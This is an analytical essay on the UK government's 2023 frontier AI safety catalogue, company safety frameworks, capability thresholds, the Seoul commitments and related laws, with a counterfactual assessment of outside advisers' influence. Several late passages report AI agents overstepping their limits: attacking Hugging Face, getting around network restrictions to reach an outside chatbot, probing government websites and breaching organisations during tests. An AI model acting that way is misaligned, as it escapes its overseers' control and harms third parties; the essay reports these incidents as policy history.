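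Some details of the commitments are closer to the catalogue, such as assessing the "residual" risk after adding safeguards and consulting governments about where to set thresholds. A government is more likely than a company to have asked for that consultation. The UK co-hosted the summit and secured the signatures, so its influence on the commitments is documented, but the catalogue's influence on the threshold paragraphs is only probable. The catalogue had drawn on company policies, so a shared idea could have reached Seoul through DSIT, directly from the companies, or both.

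### Who published a framework

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. The landing page for the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, days before the summit in Paris.

Many signatories missed the deadline. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named seven that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had applied a stricter test that February. It judged that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project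 Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

By December 2025, NVIDIA had published a framework, and METR counted twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories, ten of them from the original sixteen companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

Sixty per cent is a poor result for a promise that mainly required companies to publish a document, but it is much better than the response to Donelan's request in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. The best examples of that effect are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had no framework in 2023.

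### How many thresholds outsiders could test

In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, gives a more favourable account in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which states that all safety frameworks establish thresholds in advance.

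Part of the difference is in definition. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, and higher scores require more senior approval, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At level 5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment. This is a kind of risk threshold, but it determines who makes the decision rather than which result would stop the model.

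A threshold also has to be clear enough for outsiders to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for danger. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

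By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, nine had capability thresholds, and at most four had made much progress towards stating those thresholds in numbers. The last figure doesn't exactly measure how many had testable thresholds, because observers can agree on whether a model has crossed a well-written threshold even if it contains no number. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what companies had written, so their grades don't measure what the companies did.

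The wording of three thresholds shows how much can depend on the comparison a company chooses.

- *Anthropic* asked in 2025 whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. "Significantly" is as hard to test here as it was in DSIT's own example.
- *OpenAI* asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help with known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, the threshold does not move as other AI models improve.
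- *Meta* asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model no longer enables the scenario uniquely and may pass.

Governments had hoped to go further than separate company thresholds, and at the end of the Seoul summit 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Koessler and colleagues reported that participants in discussions linked to the Paris summit still found it difficult to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

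In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a method for doing this. For each way of misusing a model, they estimate the expected harm in a year:

*expected harm* = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The extra harm due to AI is the difference between the result with the model and the result without it. This difference is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API, less for restricted access, and possibly more for published weights.

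Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the harm rises to $18 million, so the model adds $8 million. If publishing the weights triples the exposure, it adds $24 million. A threshold of $20 million would then allow the company to offer the model through an API but not to publish its weights. (These figures are invented.)

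The method makes companies' assumptions visible, but it cannot supply the missing data. Anterola and colleagues call their own values illustrative. Even their baseline for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

### Thresholds and notices in law

Two jurisdictions have since put company frameworks into law. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. This requirement improves on both UK texts, because without it, a model that had crossed every threshold could not trigger further action.

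California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones.

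Both laws also require developers to notify the authorities, but at different points from the catalogue. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model above the compute threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Under the catalogue, a company would have given notice before anything went wrong, when its own tests showed that a model had reached a threshold.

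Neither law is known to draw on the catalogue. The Seoul commitments are a more plausible link. Lawmakers could require frameworks more easily once most leading companies had published one, and several had done so to keep the commitments, which the UK had helped to obtain. The UK had no equivalent requirement.

### The promise to stop

By December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, and nine for halting deployment. Many of these conditions were weak. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for committing to halt when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%, although xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

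Anthropic's 2025 policy already said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the risk. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy went further and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 among at least eight versions of the policy since 2023.

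This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for competition. The signatories did say their approaches might evolve, and promised only to explain the changes, which Anthropic could cite in its defense. But that clause covers how a company meets the commitments, and one of the commitments is not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control. The text does not give anyone the job of deciding the question.

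Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had listed them as a possible serious risk but described the threshold as "not clear at present", and Anthropic never set one. Anthropic was therefore making a case-by-case decision, not enforcing a cyber threshold in its policy, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The decision was at least as cautious as many thresholds would have required.

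OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, which it revised in 2025. Under the 2023 version, a model would reach the "Critical" level if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model could reach the level sooner. Under both versions, a model would also reach it if it could plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction. A Critical model needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

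On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is the best example of a preset threshold causing a pause, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, much as a buffer threshold is meant to ensure. But OpenAI had another reason for caution, because three weeks earlier it had discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

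On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI responded to the crossing of its highest threshold with safeguards rather than a halt. That is consistent with the Seoul commitments if the safeguards were good enough, which was for OpenAI to judge.

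Most of OpenAI's other pauses were responses to incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. In September, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to an agent that got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

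| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra without stronger controls | Critical cyber threshold, after an incident |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of training for deployment; largest run held until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, with the Critical warning as a possible factor |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents acting outside their limits |
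| Reported 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The last case came from a test, as DSIT had intended, but OpenAI is not known to have decided in advance what result would count as a failure. Anthropic's pauses that summer also followed incidents. It halted external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

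Thresholds could not easily have caught these failures. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and an agent can leave its permitted network without crossing a threshold in any of these areas. Stelling and colleagues had found that no company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. DSIT had advised companies to take account of unexpected observations, but the Seoul commitments left this out.

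## Whether a government would have produced this framework alone

DSIT probably took the idea of thresholds from ARC Evals and Anthropic. The government might have developed the framework without them, perhaps later or in another form.

"Without them" could mean several things:

- *Without outside advisers*, such as ARC Evals, GovAI and CLTR.
- *Without company precedent*, chiefly Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's decision to let ARC test GPT-4.
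- *Without the UK acting first*, so that another government had to make the first move.

The answers differ, and they also vary between parts of the framework.

### Influence and counterfactual impact

A text influences a policy if the drafters take something from it. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A text can have a lot of influence but little counterfactual impact if someone else would soon have supplied the same idea.

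If ARC Evals had never published its explanation of responsible scaling policies, DSIT's officials could have found nearly all the same elements in Anthropic's policy, which had come out a week earlier. If Anthropic had published nothing, they could have used the ARC Evals explanation. Losing either text would therefore have changed little, compared with losing both or losing the small group of researchers who had been working on these ideas since the spring, either of which would have changed much more.

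DSIT needed both a text to borrow from and a summit to set a deadline for the threshold chapter. If it had lacked either, it might not have published the chapter in October 2023. The people behind the text and those behind the summit can therefore each claim full credit for the chapter, even though this adds up to more than 100%.

The date matters too. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a government adopts a practice by a certain date with outside help, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so without help. Then

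*impact* = *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>

As an invented example, suppose the government had an 80% chance of adopting threshold-based testing by October 2023 with outside help and a 20% chance without it. The help would have raised the chance by 60 percentage points. If the chances by the end of 2024 were 90% and 70%, the difference would be only 20 points. An adviser who says the 2023 document would have been different without help and a sceptic who says the practice was coming anyway can therefore both be right.

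### The case that the government needed help

The UK government's March 2023 white paper mentioned existential risk in a boxed section and proposed no test for it. At the time, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. When he left the civil service in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, which implies that he started before April 2023, the date given in other accounts. Whichever date is right, the department depended heavily on one person for its knowledge of frontier models.

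The negotiations over access show what this meant in practice. After Sunak's June speech, officials asked the companies for their models' weights, and the companies refused. According to TIME, it soon became clear that the government could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. A team with more experience of testing would probably have worked out what access it needed before asking for the companies' most valuable property. (The request was not absurd in itself. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, later said the institute would ask again if its research came to need weights.)

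Outsiders may have suggested the summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in May that the UK could lead an international meeting on AI governance, but TIME reports that the government was already planning the summit when Sunak invited them.

Earlier awareness of extreme AI risk had not led the government to adopt a policy, test or threshold. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". The government's 2021 National AI Strategy proposed, near its end, future work on catastrophic risks.

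Most other governments had done even less. In *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview after the summit, Clifford said he had been surprised by how much of an outlier the UK was in building state capacity on AI. He had found that relatively few countries outside the United States and China had considered how AI would change them. If the typical government did nothing in 2023, something unusual must explain why Britain's acted, and expert help is a reasonable candidate.

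### The case that it was coming anyway

ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation for the framework. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and politicians could try it. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation". But Collins cited the open letter that called for a pause in AI training, so this pressure was not wholly separate from the AI safety movement.

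The security argument needed less specialist knowledge, and a national security official could reach its conclusion from a few facts. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had so far brought more ability, but nobody could predict which abilities would appear.

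Sunak also had his own reasons to act, since he wanted technology to bring economic growth and the UK to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Clifford attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act and that the UK was small and nimble enough to do so. The idea of convening other countries went back to at least 2018, when the House of Lords committee on AI proposed a global summit, to be held in London by the end of 2019, on the ethical use of AI. The UK was also home to Google DeepMind, which gave ministers access to people like Demis Hassabis, and the Vaccine Taskforce was a recent model for a small team with authority to move fast.

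These reasons explain quite well why a British government would hold an AI summit in 2023 and set up a team to prepare for it, but not why it would advise a company to choose a test result in advance and be ready to stop training if a model reached it. Someone had to bring that idea to DSIT, since it did not come from the release of ChatGPT or from the Vaccine Taskforce.

### What other governments did

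President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days after DSIT published the catalogue. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models (Federal Register, 2023). Until officials settled on a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold suggests that the drafters knew compute alone was a poor guide to danger.

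Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, whereas the British practices were voluntary. The tests included checks on whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire, could find and exploit software flaws, or could replicate itself. The rules set no test result at which a company had to stop, but a company with an alarming result had to disclose it and describe what it had done about it.

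The G7 countries, including the UK, issued a code of conduct on the same day. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it as voluntary guidance. According to the National Law Review, the G7 began the process behind it in May 2023, before Sunak announced his summit. The code, reproduced in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), calls for developers to test at several checkpoints for weapons assistance, offensive cyber skills and self-replication. Under the code, they should also not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not specify what result would show that a risk was substantial.

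The G7 code is the most useful comparison, because the British government was party to both texts and published them within days of each other. Only the text that DSIT controlled had thresholds. This suggests that no government would yet have written thresholds down that October. But the G7 code may instead have lacked them because its members had to agree on every line and had started months earlier, so an idea that companies published in September had little chance of getting in.

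The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations was a tenth of the American one. It is based on the amount of compute rather than what a model can do in a test. Only a handful of models exceeded it when negotiators proposed it, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and the AI Act did not pass until March 2024. The EU added a requirement for risk tiers later, after many companies had published frameworks.

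Clifford told MPs that China's existing rules were much more stringent than anything in the West, though he said he was not an expert. He thought the reason was partly political, since a state without freedom of speech needs to lock models down more tightly. Controlling what a chatbot may say is a different aim from finding out whether it can help build a weapon.

| Measure | Trigger | Response | Capability threshold tied to a set action? |
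|---|---|---|---|
| UK catalogue, October 2023 | Risk level or test result that the company chooses | Agreed safeguards, notice to government, readiness to pause | Yes, though voluntary and without values |
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Reports to government | No |
| G7 code, October 2023 | None specified | Testing and reducing risks | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Legal duties | No |
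| Chinese rules in 2023 | Not described by Clifford | Tight controls on models | None in Clifford's account |

These five cases are not independent, because some of the same companies and researchers advised several of the governments. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code built on the White House commitments of July, which had no thresholds either. The British, American and G7 texts all name self-replication, a danger ARC had tested GPT-4 for. Clifford also came across it in Beijing, where staff at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation that covered autonomous replication and weapons of mass destruction. He told ChinaTalk that their list of risks was extremely similar to what he would expect in a post on an effective altruism forum, but that he did not know how much one had caused the other.

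So agreement between governments on which dangers to test for is weak evidence that each would have identified them without help. Their preference for compute thresholds is slightly better evidence of what each would have done alone. The UK suggested a duty to report large models in its March white paper, before it had a team of AI safety experts, and the US and EU both chose compute thresholds. A regulator can use a compute threshold without knowing how to test a model. If DSIT had worked with fewer outsiders in 2023, it would most likely have produced a reporting rule based on compute and a list of dangers to test for.

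A later American case is a better test of whether thresholds would have come eventually. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CIO Dive reported that his administration considered the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome. In April 2026, Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump signed his own order on 2 June.

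Trump's executive order has a classified threshold for "covered" models, which depends partly on a benchmark of cyber abilities. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that developers can give the government access to these models 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long.

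This is a capability threshold tied to a set action, although the action is voluntary access rather than a pause. It came from an administration that had begun by dismantling its predecessor's safety rules, so even a reluctant government can apparently change course if a model is worrying enough. But it came 31 months after the catalogue and depended on company practice, because officials learned of the danger from Anthropic and companies had by then been using thresholds for almost three years.

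### How likely each part was

Treating frontier AI as a safety matter was the most likely of the framework's five main parts to happen anyway. The G7 was already discussing guardrails for advanced AI models in May 2023, and in June the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act. Both came before the Bletchley summit, which Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI models and safety. With DeepMind based in London, the British government would have been very unlikely to ignore the subject.

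Outsiders probably had more influence on the emphasis. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Without the warnings from researchers and company heads that spring, he might have talked more about misinformation, bias and jobs.

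A state testing team was also likely, though not as soon. The government had the money and an existing taskforce, and the security services had reason to want the results. In November 2023 the UK government said it had spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. The United States announced its own institute the same week as the summit, and Biden's order gave the energy secretary until late July 2024 to put in place a plan for tools to test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Some government would therefore have been testing models by the end of 2024.

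A British team made up of existing civil servants could have had the same name and budget but found out much less. TIME put AISI's budget at about ten times that of the American institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that two years earlier he would have expected a government body for testing models before release to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that the British one moved as fast as a start-up. It did so in large part because AISI hired people from AI companies and safety groups.

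The threshold language depended most on outside help. Without ARC Evals and the other advisers, DSIT could still have copied Anthropic's policy, but it would have had only the 38 days between that policy and the catalogue to turn one company's rules into advice for all companies. ARC Evals had already done that work. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* says that the think tank contributed to and reviewed parts of the catalogue, "especially around model reporting and information sharing practices" and companies' risk governance, but does not mention thresholds. Without CLTR, the reporting chapter would probably have been weakened more than the one on capability scaling.

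If no company had adopted a scaling policy, DSIT would have lost its main justification, which was that companies were already putting the framework into action. British officials could still have drawn on nuclear and workplace safety regulation, which had long set limits on acceptable risk, and they might have asked AI companies to say how much risk they would tolerate. ARC Evals and Anthropic had taken the further step of connecting such a limit to tests on a model, and the tests to a pause.

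AISI's progress suggests that producing this framework was not easy for a government. In January 2025, according to TIME, the institute was still developing capability thresholds that might one day trigger stricter regulation, although it had had more than a year and some of the best specialists available. This evidence is limited because choosing threshold values is much harder than recommending that companies set thresholds.

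Sunak's government would probably have asked the companies for their policies even without the threshold idea, because the White House had obtained public commitments in July and the government needed something to show at its summit. But it could not have asked them when they would consider it "unsafe to continue". Without that question, the companies could have answered by restating their July commitments, and nobody would have seen that only Anthropic had a full answer to it.

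The testing agreement is the hardest to judge, because it depended on the companies' consent. TIME describes the UK as the first country to get frontier companies to promise access before release. The companies then agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. OpenAI had already let ARC test GPT-4, which must have made Sunak's request easier to accept. Without that precedent, the companies would have had little experience of giving anyone such access.

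Even with all this help, the outcome was uncertain. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written after the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said that its announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. Clifford told MPs that his own expectations that summer had been similar. Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details about the promised access. If the UK had not tried, the Americans would probably have reached a similar arrangement, as they did with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, though the British example may have helped them.

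In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least two in three, and "unlikely" means a chance of at most one in three. These are judgements, and the dates are less certain than the order of the rows.

| Part of the framework | Without outside advisers | Without company precedent | If another government had to go first | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI as a safety matter | Likely by the end of 2023 | Likely by the end of 2023 | Already under way in the G7, US and EU | High |
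| State testing team | Likely by the end of 2024, but weaker | Likely by the end of 2024 | Likely in the US by the end of 2024 | Medium |
| Threshold language | Unlikely by October 2023; about even by the end of 2024 | Unlikely before 2025 | Unlikely before May 2024 | Medium that help mattered; low on dates |
| Request for company policies | Likely by the summit, without the question on when to stop | Likely by the summit, with vaguer questions | The US had obtained commitments in July 2023 | Medium |
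| Testing agreement | About even by the end of 2023 | Unlikely in 2023 | Likely in the US by the end of 2024 | Low |

### What seven months could have changed

DSIT published its catalogue on 27 October 2023, 207 days before the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024. If governments would have adopted thresholds at the summit anyway, the catalogue brought thresholds into government guidance almost seven months early.

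Those months probably did not prevent a disaster. The catalogue was not binding, and the models of the time were still largely unable to do the most dangerous tasks. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and, according to TIME's sources, found no significant new risks. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul had published or begun them before the catalogue appeared.

The time may have been more useful as preparation. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already been asked publicly when they would stop, and outsiders had marked them down for their answers, so the idea of a framework was not new to them when officials asked them in Seoul to promise one. The British officials also had a definition of frontier AI ready.

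If the Seoul text depended on this preparation, seven months is an underestimate. Say there was a one-in-three chance that, without the catalogue, Seoul would have produced only a general statement, and thresholds would have had to wait for the Paris summit in February 2025. That was about 15 months after the catalogue. The expected gain is then

(2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 15) ≈ 10 months

The one-in-three figure is invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that companies would never have made the promise. By the time of the Paris summit, Trump had rescinded Biden's order. The AI Now Institute describes how quickly the agreement on guardrails disappeared. It notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Companies that signed in May 2024 might have refused nine months later, when they had less reason to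 fear that binding rules would follow.

Clifford made a similar point about the Bletchley Declaration. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers had felt far behind in November 2023 but had since regained confidence. He was not sure China would have agreed to even a general statement if the summit had taken place the following May, though he allowed that this might be too pessimistic. He had helped organise the summit, so he had an interest in thinking its timing was good.

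The early start may also have delayed legislation. When MPs asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill, she pointed to the voluntary testing agreement. CLTR welcomed the catalogue but wanted governments to do more, by the Seoul summit, to tell companies what safe development should look like, "rather than looking to them too much for the answers". If voluntary promises made it easier for ministers to put off a law, the delay in enforcing thresholds offset some of the time gained by setting them early. Any such delay was probably small. Sunak had said before the summit that the UK would not "rush to regulate", and the Labour government that replaced his in July 2024 had promised binding rules but did not introduce a bill in its first months either.
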